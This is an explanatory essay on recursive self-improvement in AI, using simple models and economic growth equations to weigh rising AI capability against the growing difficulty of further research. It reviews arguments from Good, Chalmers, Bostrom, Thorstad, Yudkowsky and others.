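# AI capability growth and rising problem difficulty in recursive self-improvement

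## The question and the concepts it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion." Parts of the process now exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the examples of AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, and of an earlier system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

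With each round of recursive self-improvement, AI systems become better researchers, so a given piece of work takes them less time. The remaining improvements also become harder, because an idea can be discovered only once and the easy ones tend to be found first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that are gone: developers have removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The question is which effect is larger, and so whether each improvement takes less or more time than the last.

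The answer affects how much warning society gets. Ord argues that with larger jumps from one release to the next, nobody has the chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems before far stronger ones arrive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that sudden gains leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

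### A loop with two numbers

*Why AI may not foom*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an improvement by the factor u by which it multiplies a system's performance and the amount d of intellectual labour it takes. ("Foom" is forum slang for a sudden runaway.) Changing these definitions slightly gives a loop that can be worked out by hand, in which each round multiplies ability by u and needs d times as much work as the round before. Time is work divided by ability, so each round takes d/u times as long as the last.

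With u = 1.5 and d = 1.2, the ratio d/u is 0.8, so each round takes a fifth less time than the last. If the first round takes a year, the infinite series of rounds takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years. With u = 1.2 and d = 1.5, the ratio is 1.25, so each round takes a quarter longer than the last and the total time grows without limit.

| | Accelerating loop (u = 1.5, d = 1.2) | Slowing loop (u = 1.2, d = 1.5) |
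|---|---|---|
| Length of second round | 0.8 years | 1.25 years |
| Length of tenth round | 49 days | 7.5 years |
| Work in tenth round (first = 1) | 5.2 | 38 |
| Time for ten rounds | 4.5 years | 33 years |
| Ability after ten rounds (start = 1) | 58 | 6.2 |

The work grows in both columns, so the fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on how the rise in difficulty compares with the rise in ability over the same round. When u and d are equal, every round takes the same time. This matches the forum post's condition for a steady pace, which is that difficulty doubles each time ability doubles.

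The figure of five years is somewhat doubtful. It depends on u and d never changing, and by the thirtieth round the system would be building its successor in under fourteen hours. Whether a round's duration, or "generation time", can get that short is a separate question from how much the round gains. The figure also depends on the strong assumption that 50% more ability yields 50% more research. Economists typically relax this kind of assumption by using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If research speed has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to ability, then multiplying ability by 1.5 multiplies research speed only by the square root of 1.5, about 1.22. The ratio in the accelerating loop then rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the endless series adds up to about fifty years instead of five.

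### Ability and work

"Ability" in this toy loop combines capability and efficiency. Capability is which tasks an AI system can do, and how well. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, so efficiency doubles when the computing power required halves. A system gains capability if it goes from doing 60 out of a hundred research tasks to doing 70, and gains efficiency if it does the same 60 on half the chips. Tadepalli keeps the two apart because neither can replace the other. However little computing power the copies of a system need, a human still has to do any task that none of them can do. Tadepalli measures efficiency by the research output of automated researchers per unit of computing power, on tasks they can already do. Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the computing power that training takes.

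"Work" here means research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI systems working as researchers, and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth rate by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. For example, if a laboratory splits its spending equally between staff, which grows by 20% a year, and computing power for experiments, which grows by 40%, its research effort grows by 30% a year.

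*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) counts human work and machine work separately because they can move in opposite directions, which a single total would hide. Suppose one improvement took 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 machine hours, and the next comparable one takes 60 and 3,000. Human work has fallen by 40%, while machine work has tripled. If researchers' time limits the project's pace, the second improvement will take less time to arrive than the first.

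### What gets easier

The claim that better AI makes hard problems easier can mean three things. The first, which is close to certain, is that a fixed problem becomes easier for a better system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training a language model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. The other two meanings are less certain. One is that the next improvement takes less time than the last, and the other is that the proportional growth rate of AI, its percentage gain per year, is rising.

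After ten rounds, the system in the slowing loop does any fixed piece of research in about a sixth of the original time, so every problem that existed at the start has become much easier. Yet the tenth round took seven and a half times as long as the first, and growth fell from 20% a year in the first round to about 2.5% a year in the tenth. Sunehag concludes that to find out whether improving has become easier, one must judge each step against the system that produced it, not against a fixed mark. For example, a falling price for GPT-2-level performance doesn't show how much the next advance at the frontier will cost.

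If every round brings the same proportional gain, the growth rate rises when rounds get shorter, and only then. If the gains vary, either can happen without the other. For example, if a twelve-month round that raises ability by 50% is followed by a ten-month round that raises it by 20%, the second round is shorter but growth falls from 3.4% to 1.8% a month. Ord gives the opposite example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Its growth is speeding up, but if each month is one round, the rounds are not getting shorter.

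### What "rate" means

"Rate of improvement" can also mean several things. It can mean the gain per round, which is 50% in the accelerating loop and 20% in the slowing one. It can mean the gain per year, which also depends on how long the rounds last. Or it can mean how much ability rises for a given increase in research effort.

Speed per year is the easiest to observe but a poor guide to the rest. If the slowing loop had twelve times the staff and chips, and this made everything in it twelve times as fast, its first round would take a month. It would then stay ahead of the accelerating loop for more than three years, even though each of its rounds would take longer than the one before. The extra resources shorten every round by the same factor, so they don't change the ratio d/u. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same result with a fuller model,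 which compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, higher baseline productivity speeds up progress without changing whether gains amplify or die away from one development cycle to the next. Rapid growth is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and a loop that has just begun to amplify may look like ordinary progress for some time. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve is not enough to determine which kind of loop produced it.

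Growth relative to effort does separate the two loops. Once the accelerating loop has run for a while, each doubling of the total work done so far brings about 2.2 doublings of ability, compared with 0.45 in the slowing loop. This number is called the return to research, and the dividing line is one. When the return is below one, as Tadepalli puts it, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires.

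### When the loop sustains itself

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement. Suppose ten researchers do the work of twelve when an AI system helps them build its successor, and the work of fifteen when that successor helps them build the next system. Ord would count this as recursive self-improvement, because the broad use of the term includes cases where humans still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon taper off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that AI has not yet reached that point. Each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could then build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

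Sunehag's criterion concerns efficiency, not autonomy. A successor must be able to make a comparable improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same work, and this must continue over several generations. Whether the accelerating loop meets the criterion depends on where its u comes from. If better software gets 1.5 times as much research out of the same chips each round, the machine work per round falls by a fifth. If the developer instead uses 1.5 times as many chips each round, the rounds shorten just as much, but the machine work per round rises by a fifth and the loop fails the criterion. Progress can therefore speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more work than the last, provided resources grow fast enough.

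Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the proportional growth rate of AI progress rises without any growth in human researchers or computing hardware. Whether this happens depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency when efficiency rises by 1% and people and chips are held constant. If the yearly gain rises by only 0.5%, it has grown less than efficiency itself, so the percentage growth rate falls. If it rises by exactly 1%, the growth rate stays the same. If it rises by 1.5%, the growth rate rises, and the higher efficiency raises it again. When better software alone drives such an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee one, because automated researchers also run out of easy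 ideas.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so a quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a month reaches 200 after ten months. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, and at 10% a month the same quantity reaches 259. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage goes up. If Ord's sequence of 10%, 20% and 30% continues to 100% in the tenth month, the quantity reaches about 6,700.

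Singular growth is even more extreme. The quantity passes every bound before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, comes to four years. This is the two-number loop with u = 2 and d = 1, meaning that difficulty doesn't increase. The accelerating loop is also singular, at five years. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; a model of this kind can fit part of the curve well and still break down before the date. A rising growth rate also doesn't imply a singularity. A quantity that grows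 by 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on forever is still finite on every date.

How fast growth appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every five years is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and Ord sees no settled fact about which description is the natural one. Measures of general AI ability have the same problem, so a claim that growth is exponential, or faster, means little without a stated scale. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every bound by a certain date, is still singular on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm also passes every bound by that date. A scale with a maximum cannot show singular growth. For example, a machine's average time between failures can go to infinity on the day its reliability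 reaches 100%, but its reliability never exceeds 100%.

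## Arguments in words, from Good to the present

Most later writers either repair or attack an argument from Good's 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
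4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and the machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow, because "better" can mean better by any amount. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a counterexample in which each generation gains half as much as the one before. If the first machine starts at 1 and the first gain is ½, later machines reach 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none ever reaches 2.

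Good's conclusion can also fail even if intelligence has no upper limit. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a case in which the speed of improvement grows with the logarithm of intelligence. A machine that goes from 1,000 to 2,000 on some scale would then improve only 10% faster than before. Its intelligence would rise forever, on a curve barely steeper than a straight line, while its percentage growth would fall towards zero. According to the post, this is plausible for machine design because chess shows similar diminishing returns, though nobody can know for sure.

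### Better designers, better designs

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the premise that Good left out, a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He distinguishes AI of human level; AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it, AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ to AI++ within decades more. The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on the proportionality thesis, which rules out Walsh's series. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the 25th is more than ten times as good as the starting point and the 73rd more than a thousand times.

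Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He argues that a small difference in design capacity enabled Turing to design a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections. First, the comparison covers only one moment, very early in computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful, so a sceptic can accept it without expecting the same returns many generations later. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers did recognise the problem of diminishing returns, which he called perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the thesis.

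Better evidence would still leave a gap, because the thesis is about how much each generation improves, not how long it takes. Suppose every generation is 10% better, as the thesis requires, but each improvement needs 20% more work than the last. Each generation then takes 9% longer than the one before. If the first takes a year, a tenfold gain takes 86 years and a thousandfold gain about 6,300. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" like the one Solomonoff imagined, and notes that either could happen without the other.

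Walsh also objects that skill at a task is different from skill at improving the way one learns the task. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people still improved by hand. The distinction is sound, but the example is dated. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), a sceptical essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, grants that language models are becoming core to developing language models. Walsh's point therefore becomes a question of how much of a gain in general ability carries over to AI research.

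### Reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a long-standing advocate of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, treats thinking as something that a machine can invest in improving itself. More computing power, faster computers or better algorithms let the machine do more intellectual work, which it uses to improve itself further. If the return on that work is high enough, growth feeds on itself. The argument does not require every generation to improve by a fixed proportion.

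One of Yudkowsky's arguments for a high return starts from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a partly hypothetical exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the law to hold even after machines surpassed humans. Minds running a million times as fast as human ones would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in 20.9 hours, and Yudkowsky questioned whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. They would need 47 seconds if thinking were the only input.

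The example shows that a trend measured per year depends on who does the research. A single speed-up, like extra staff and chips, shortens every round by the same factor, so the example doesn't show acceleration. Acceleration requires each new chip to speed up the minds by more than it raises the difficulty of developing the next chip. According to the blog post, inputs other than thinking would determine the rate of progress at such speeds.

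Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build things that he calls a thousand times as neat as anything chimpanzees build. Natural selection, working steadily and without insight, apparently produced this difference without meeting diminishing returns. *Why AI may not foom* replies that evolution could work on many things at once, including neuron density, connections per neuron and the calories made available by cooking, whereas a program confined to its own hardware can improve only its software. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual transition, has a stronger reply. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could remain unrealized until a small change made them possible. AI companies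 look for useful abilities directly and are less likely to miss such gains.

Christiano nevertheless accepts that AI which develops better AI will lead to runaway growth; the disagreement is about how suddenly this will happen. Christiano argues that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it, so world output should double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

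Yudkowsky has also compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each atom that splits causes, on average, a certain number of others to split. If that number is 0.9994, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.0006, the reaction grows without limit. By analogy, self-improvement should either die out or explode. The comparison is useful for showing whether growth continues, but misleading about its speed. At either value, activity takes about 1,155 generations to halve or double. In Enrico Fermi's pile, that many generations took two minutes because neutrons multiply quickly, and *Why AI may not foom* rightly objects that the comparison doesn't determine the pace for an AI.

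### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined both forces in one formula, in which the rate of change of intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad sets out this formula and then criticises it.

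Suppose the system does its own research, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential and may be slow. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate of I² and becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom assumed this last case. In the worked example Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

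To explain why recalcitrance would fall, Bostrom supposes that, before AI contributes much, a roughly constant research effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law plus better software. The same effort then takes the system from 100 to 200 in one period and from 200 to 400 in the next. Each added unit of capacity takes half as much effort in the second period as in the first, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

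Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the density of chips rose eighteenfold. This is historically correct, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the period contains about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the system does the research, and its research output doubles whenever its capacity does, each doubling takes 57% as long as the previous one. If the first takes two years, the whole infinite series takes less than five. Chips are Thorstad's prime example of ideas getting harder to find, yet on Bostrom's other assumptions, research difficulty rising at that rate would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

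The other assumptions are weaker. Thorstad also denies that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If each doubling of capacity raised research output by 10% instead of 100%, and the next doubling was 14% harder to achieve, each doubling would take longer than the last and growth would slow down.

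This evidence is less decisive than it looks. Linear gains in chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Doubled hardware can also run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, which raises research effort without making any copy more intelligent. Neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure the important quantity, which is how much more research a doubling of hardware makes possible. In this example, the break-even increase is 14%.

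Bostrom gives further reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on a whole library, or buy more hardware for it. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but irrelevant, because each is quick and may soon run out. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight could produce superintelligence. As Thorstad says, this is little more than a hope unless there is evidence for it.

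### Brakes

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves named the opposing intuition the "complexity brake". They argued that the more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become, so progress towards understanding cognition slows as it advances.

Research slows for two reasons, and AI affects them differently. One is that researchers must learn ever more before they can add anything, though Thorstad concedes that artificial agents excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge. The other is that the problems themselves get harder. The slowdown also may not apply to building AI at all, since the advances in deep learning that Walsh describes came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, without a theory of cognition.

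Thorstad's own version compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the time between catches grows from minutes to weeks. In drug research, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines does not help, because the easy problems run out no matter who works on them.

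All of this supports the claim that the next improvement takes more work, but a more capable system may still make it sooner. Thorstad adds that even a small rise in difficulty becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. A small rise in ability compounds in the same way. For chips, difficulty rose 14% with each doubling of density, which compounded to a factor of eighteen while density grew by a factor of about three million.

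Thorstad's argument about how long growth has to last is stronger. The paper argues against a sustained acceleration that carries machines orders of magnitude past humans, and many quantities accelerate for a while and then stop. In 1960 a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Current projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion. An acceleration that multiplied AI capability by five and then faded would be consistent with Thorstad's conclusion, though that might not reassure the people living through it.

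### Loops that did not explode

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", that the world already contains self-improving systems, such as science. Scientific results become tools for more science, yet Chollet judged progress to be roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort. The software engineer Steve Newman gives more examples in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Teachers teach other teachers without causing runaway improvement in education, and better chips run the software that designs chips.

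Newman explains such cases with a calculation. A company spends $10 million a year on making widgets and $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than sixteen years to recover the research cost. The savings can fund further research, but they are too small to sustain it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a slogan of Yudkowsky's that counters these precedents: Moore's law is exponential now, and it would be odd if it stayed exponential with the improving computers doing the research. In science, teaching and chip design, the human minds doing the work have hardly changed, so most of the loop is missing. Newman partly concedes this by remarking that human intelligence limits teaching ability. The precedents refute the idea that every feedback loop must run away, but they are poor evidence about a loop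 in which the researcher also improves.

Newman offers rough figures for that loop. AI that handles half the tasks in AI research is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, AI that handles 90% is equivalent to ten times as many, and full automation might multiply the workforce by a hundred. But computing power for experiments would not grow to match, human-written text would be of little help past the human level, and the easy ideas would be gone. Newman could imagine several years of progress at double the pace, or self-improvement that only sustains the existing pace a little longer. Newman also thinks a real acceleration is conceivable if superhuman researchers get more out of each experiment.

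Lambert, writing in March 2026, when AI systems were much stronger, still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Lambert argues that an explosion needs a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself and doesn't lose efficiency, and doubts that any of these conditions will be met. One source of lost efficiency is that AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Another is that agents working in parallel repeat one another's work, so a researcher who benefits from three or four of them will struggle to find useful work for thirty, let alone three hundred. Finally, people decide who gets computing power, and no laboratory is likely to let AI agents use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

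These losses are believable, but requiring a loop without loss is too strict, because a loop can lose some of its gains and still accelerate. In the accelerating loop, where ability grows by 50% and work by 20% each round, friction could destroy a fifth of every ability gain and the rounds would still get shorter. Friction would have to destroy three fifths of each gain to hold the loop at a steady pace. Lambert gives reasons to think friction is large but doesn't estimate how large. The limit on managing agents is also partly due to the managers being human, although Lambert expects AI managers to reach it soon enough.

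### The order of discovery

Both camps tend to talk as if the list of possible improvements were fixed. *Why AI may not foom* makes this assumption explicit. It ranks improvements by how much they gain per unit of work, and has the AI make the highest-ranked ones first. Each improvement then gains less per unit of work than the one before it, simply because the list is sorted that way.

A commenter on the post objected that if a system solves the right easy problems first, their solutions can make hard problems easy too. The reply was that the two forces compete and that it isn't obvious which is stronger.

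Suppose two improvements take 40 days each, and a testing tool that takes 10 days to build would halve the work on both. Building the tool first takes 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 days in total, while building it last takes 90. Ranking the three tasks by direct gain would lead to the slower order, because the tool improves nothing by itself and would come last.

Solving problems in the right order makes later ones take less work than they would have in another order, but that doesn't determine whether they take less work than the problem just solved. After the tool, each improvement takes 20 days, which is half as long as it would have taken without the tool but twice as long as the 10 days spent on the tool itself. If the tool had taken 30 days, the sequence would run 30, 20, 20, and the work per step would fall, even though the tool would help just as much.

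A good order can also save only a limited amount of time, at most 40 days in the example. Acceleration continues only if solutions keep opening up problems that take less time to solve. A researcher also can't always see the right order in advance. Another commenter observed that proving five colours are enough for any map takes half a page, while the proof for four colours takes hundreds of pages, and that nobody knows how hard a problem is before solving it.

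An exchange in the thread shows that whether a field seems to be running out of easy gains can depend on where one draws its boundary. The post cites an estimate that three decades of research on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster. A commenter replied that this holds for recompiling the same old program, and that a modern program for the same scientific problem, with better algorithms, is more likely to be a thousand times faster. Easy gains were running out in compiler research but were still plentiful for researchers who changed the algorithm. Thorstad's pond can therefore be nearly empty with another one close by, though the comparison doesn't show how many ponds there are.

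### Where the arguments stop

*Why AI may not foom* tries to quantify such reasoning. It supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that in 2080 an AI matches all the world's AI researchers together. The AI's software then embodies 80 years of research and gains one more year's worth each year. That is 1.25% annual growth, a doubling time of about 55 years (the post gives 58). A commenter pointed out that the starting date is arbitrary. The doubling time is 86 years if research began in 1956, seven if it began in 2070, and well over a thousand if it began with the logic of the ancient Greeks. The method assumes that software quality is proportional to the years spent on it, so it assumes an answer to the question at issue.

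Hardly anyone in this literature denies that AI capability can grow or that research problems get harder. Thorstad notes that falling research productivity is compatible with artificial researchers who are more intelligent, learn faster and remember more, and that several defenders of explosive growth build diminishing returns into their models. The disagreement is over which force is larger, and analogies to a pond, a nuclear pile or a widget factory can't settle it. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down its curve of returns on investment, so that historical evidence could refute it. Newman, who expects no explosion in the near or medium term, calls for nearly the same measurement, putting the pace of AI improvement relative to growth in research spending first among the signs to watch.

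## The growth equation: when gains outrun difficulty

Economists have had a curve of this kind since 1995. Many growth models of the time, including Paul Romer's, implied that having more researchers would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed Romer's model so that long-run growth no longer depends on the number of researchers. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from Jones's version.

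### Human researchers

The central equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. In Jones's model, A is the stock of productive ideas; in applications to AI, it is usually algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.

The duplication exponent, λ, covers what Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6 times as fast, or about 1.5 times, because some of them repeat each other's work or lose time coordinating. The difficulty exponent, β, covers the fishing-out effect, and it is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

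growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

With β = 0.4 and a constant staff, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so the next doubling takes about 32% longer. With β = 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a larger staff means permanently faster growth, as in Romer's model.

When L is fixed, growth slows for any β above zero but never stops. If the first doubling of A takes a year, the first ten doublings take 47 years with β = 0.4 and 344 years with β = 0.8.

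A growing research staff can keep A growing at a steady rate. This happens when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, because the extra researchers then exactly offset the extra difficulty. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a staff that grows by 4% a year sustains 6% annual growth in A. Doubling the staff once and then returning to 4% growth makes A grow faster for a while, but the additional discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to 6%. In the long run, the growth rate of A depends on how fast the research staff grows, which ultimately depends on population growth.

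*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) applies this to the United States. American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because people spent more years in education and a rising share of the world's effort went into research. Neither can rise forever, so growth could slow markedly. Jones adds that AI could counteract this slowdown by assisting or replacing human researchers.

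Human history offers a precedent for such a force. For most of it, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord describes a 1993 study in which the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's equations, technology and population raise each other, so growth speeds up towards a singularity. This could happen even as ideas got harder to find, provided the number of people looking for them grew fast enough.

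### AI researchers

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research, each as well as a human, on a fixed stock of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, works through this case with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

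This is the two-number loop with u = 2. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, and slows down if it grows by more.

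Jones's equation extends this to any pair of exponents. If C is the amount of computing hardware, AI labour is hardware times efficiency, or L = C · A. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, everything in front of the last factor is constant. Dividing by A once more gives:

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends on A only through the exponent λ − β. A 1% rise in A supplies 1% more labour, which speeds up research by λ%, but it also makes proportional progress β% harder. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the return to research, r = λ/β, exceeds one. Growth is exponential if λ and β are equal, and slows down if β is larger.

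Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. To avoid confusion, this section calls that exponent p and uses r for λ/β. Both equal one at the dividing line, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5.

The least secure step is L = C · A. It makes the most sense when A measures how efficiently a system uses compute when it runs, since halving the compute each copy needs makes room for twice as many copies. Much of the available data measures training efficiency, which lets a developer build a better system on the same chips but doesn't directly provide more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same condition for this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".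 It could be too cautious, since they note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a gain in capability is worth more than the equation implies.

For a similar reason, Ord says the equation describes a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. Ord sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent whenever that helps more than making them cheaper. But this holds only if the rest of the model is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists two other simplifications, which have opposite effects. The equation overstates growth by leaving out experiments, which need their own computing power, and understates it by holding the stock of chips fixed when in practice the stock is growing.

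### Three cases

The following cases vary only β, to show how much it affects the outcome. In each case, λ is 0.6, AI systems do all the research, the chips are fixed, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | same | 13% shorter |
| Length of tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
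| Time for ten doublings | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| Labour in tenth doubling (first = 1) | 1,783 | 512 | 147 |
| Time for ten doublings with δ doubled | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |

The second row comes from two opposing effects. With β = 0.8, a fixed staff would take 74% longer over each doubling than over the one before. But the AI workforce also doubles, which makes research 52% faster. Dividing 1.74 by 1.52 gives 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer. With β = 0.4, a fixed staff would take only 32% longer, so with the same 52% speed-up each doubling takes less time than the one before.

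Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the one that accelerates. In that case, the tenth doubling takes 147 times as much labour as the first, and it finishes in 3.4 months only because the workforce is 512 times as large when it begins. Sunehag describes a similar pattern in human history. Writing, printing and digital networks let people share and preserve results, so more people could work in parallel and each had less to redo. Progress could speed up when these gains outweighed the rising effort that further advances required.

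Doubling δ, the productivity of each researcher, halves every time in the table. The first doubling takes six months instead of twelve, but each later doubling is still 15% longer than the one before, equal to it, or 13% shorter, depending on the case. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also notes that this constant changes the numbers, while r can change the kind of growth. Extra chips have much the same effect as a higher δ. Doubling the hardware multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, or 1.52, at every level of A, but does not change λ − β.

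As in the two-number loop, a head start delays the outcome but doesn't change it. If only the slowing case (β = 0.8) has the doubled δ, it leads for 52 months. By then each case has doubled six times, and the accelerating case (β = 0.4) overtakes the slowing one.

Efficiency can also rise a lot even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

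The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how abruptly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. In the last column of the table, r is 1.5 and the difference is 0.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but the difference is 0.1. Each doubling is then only 7% shorter than the one before, and ten doublings take 90 months instead of 70.

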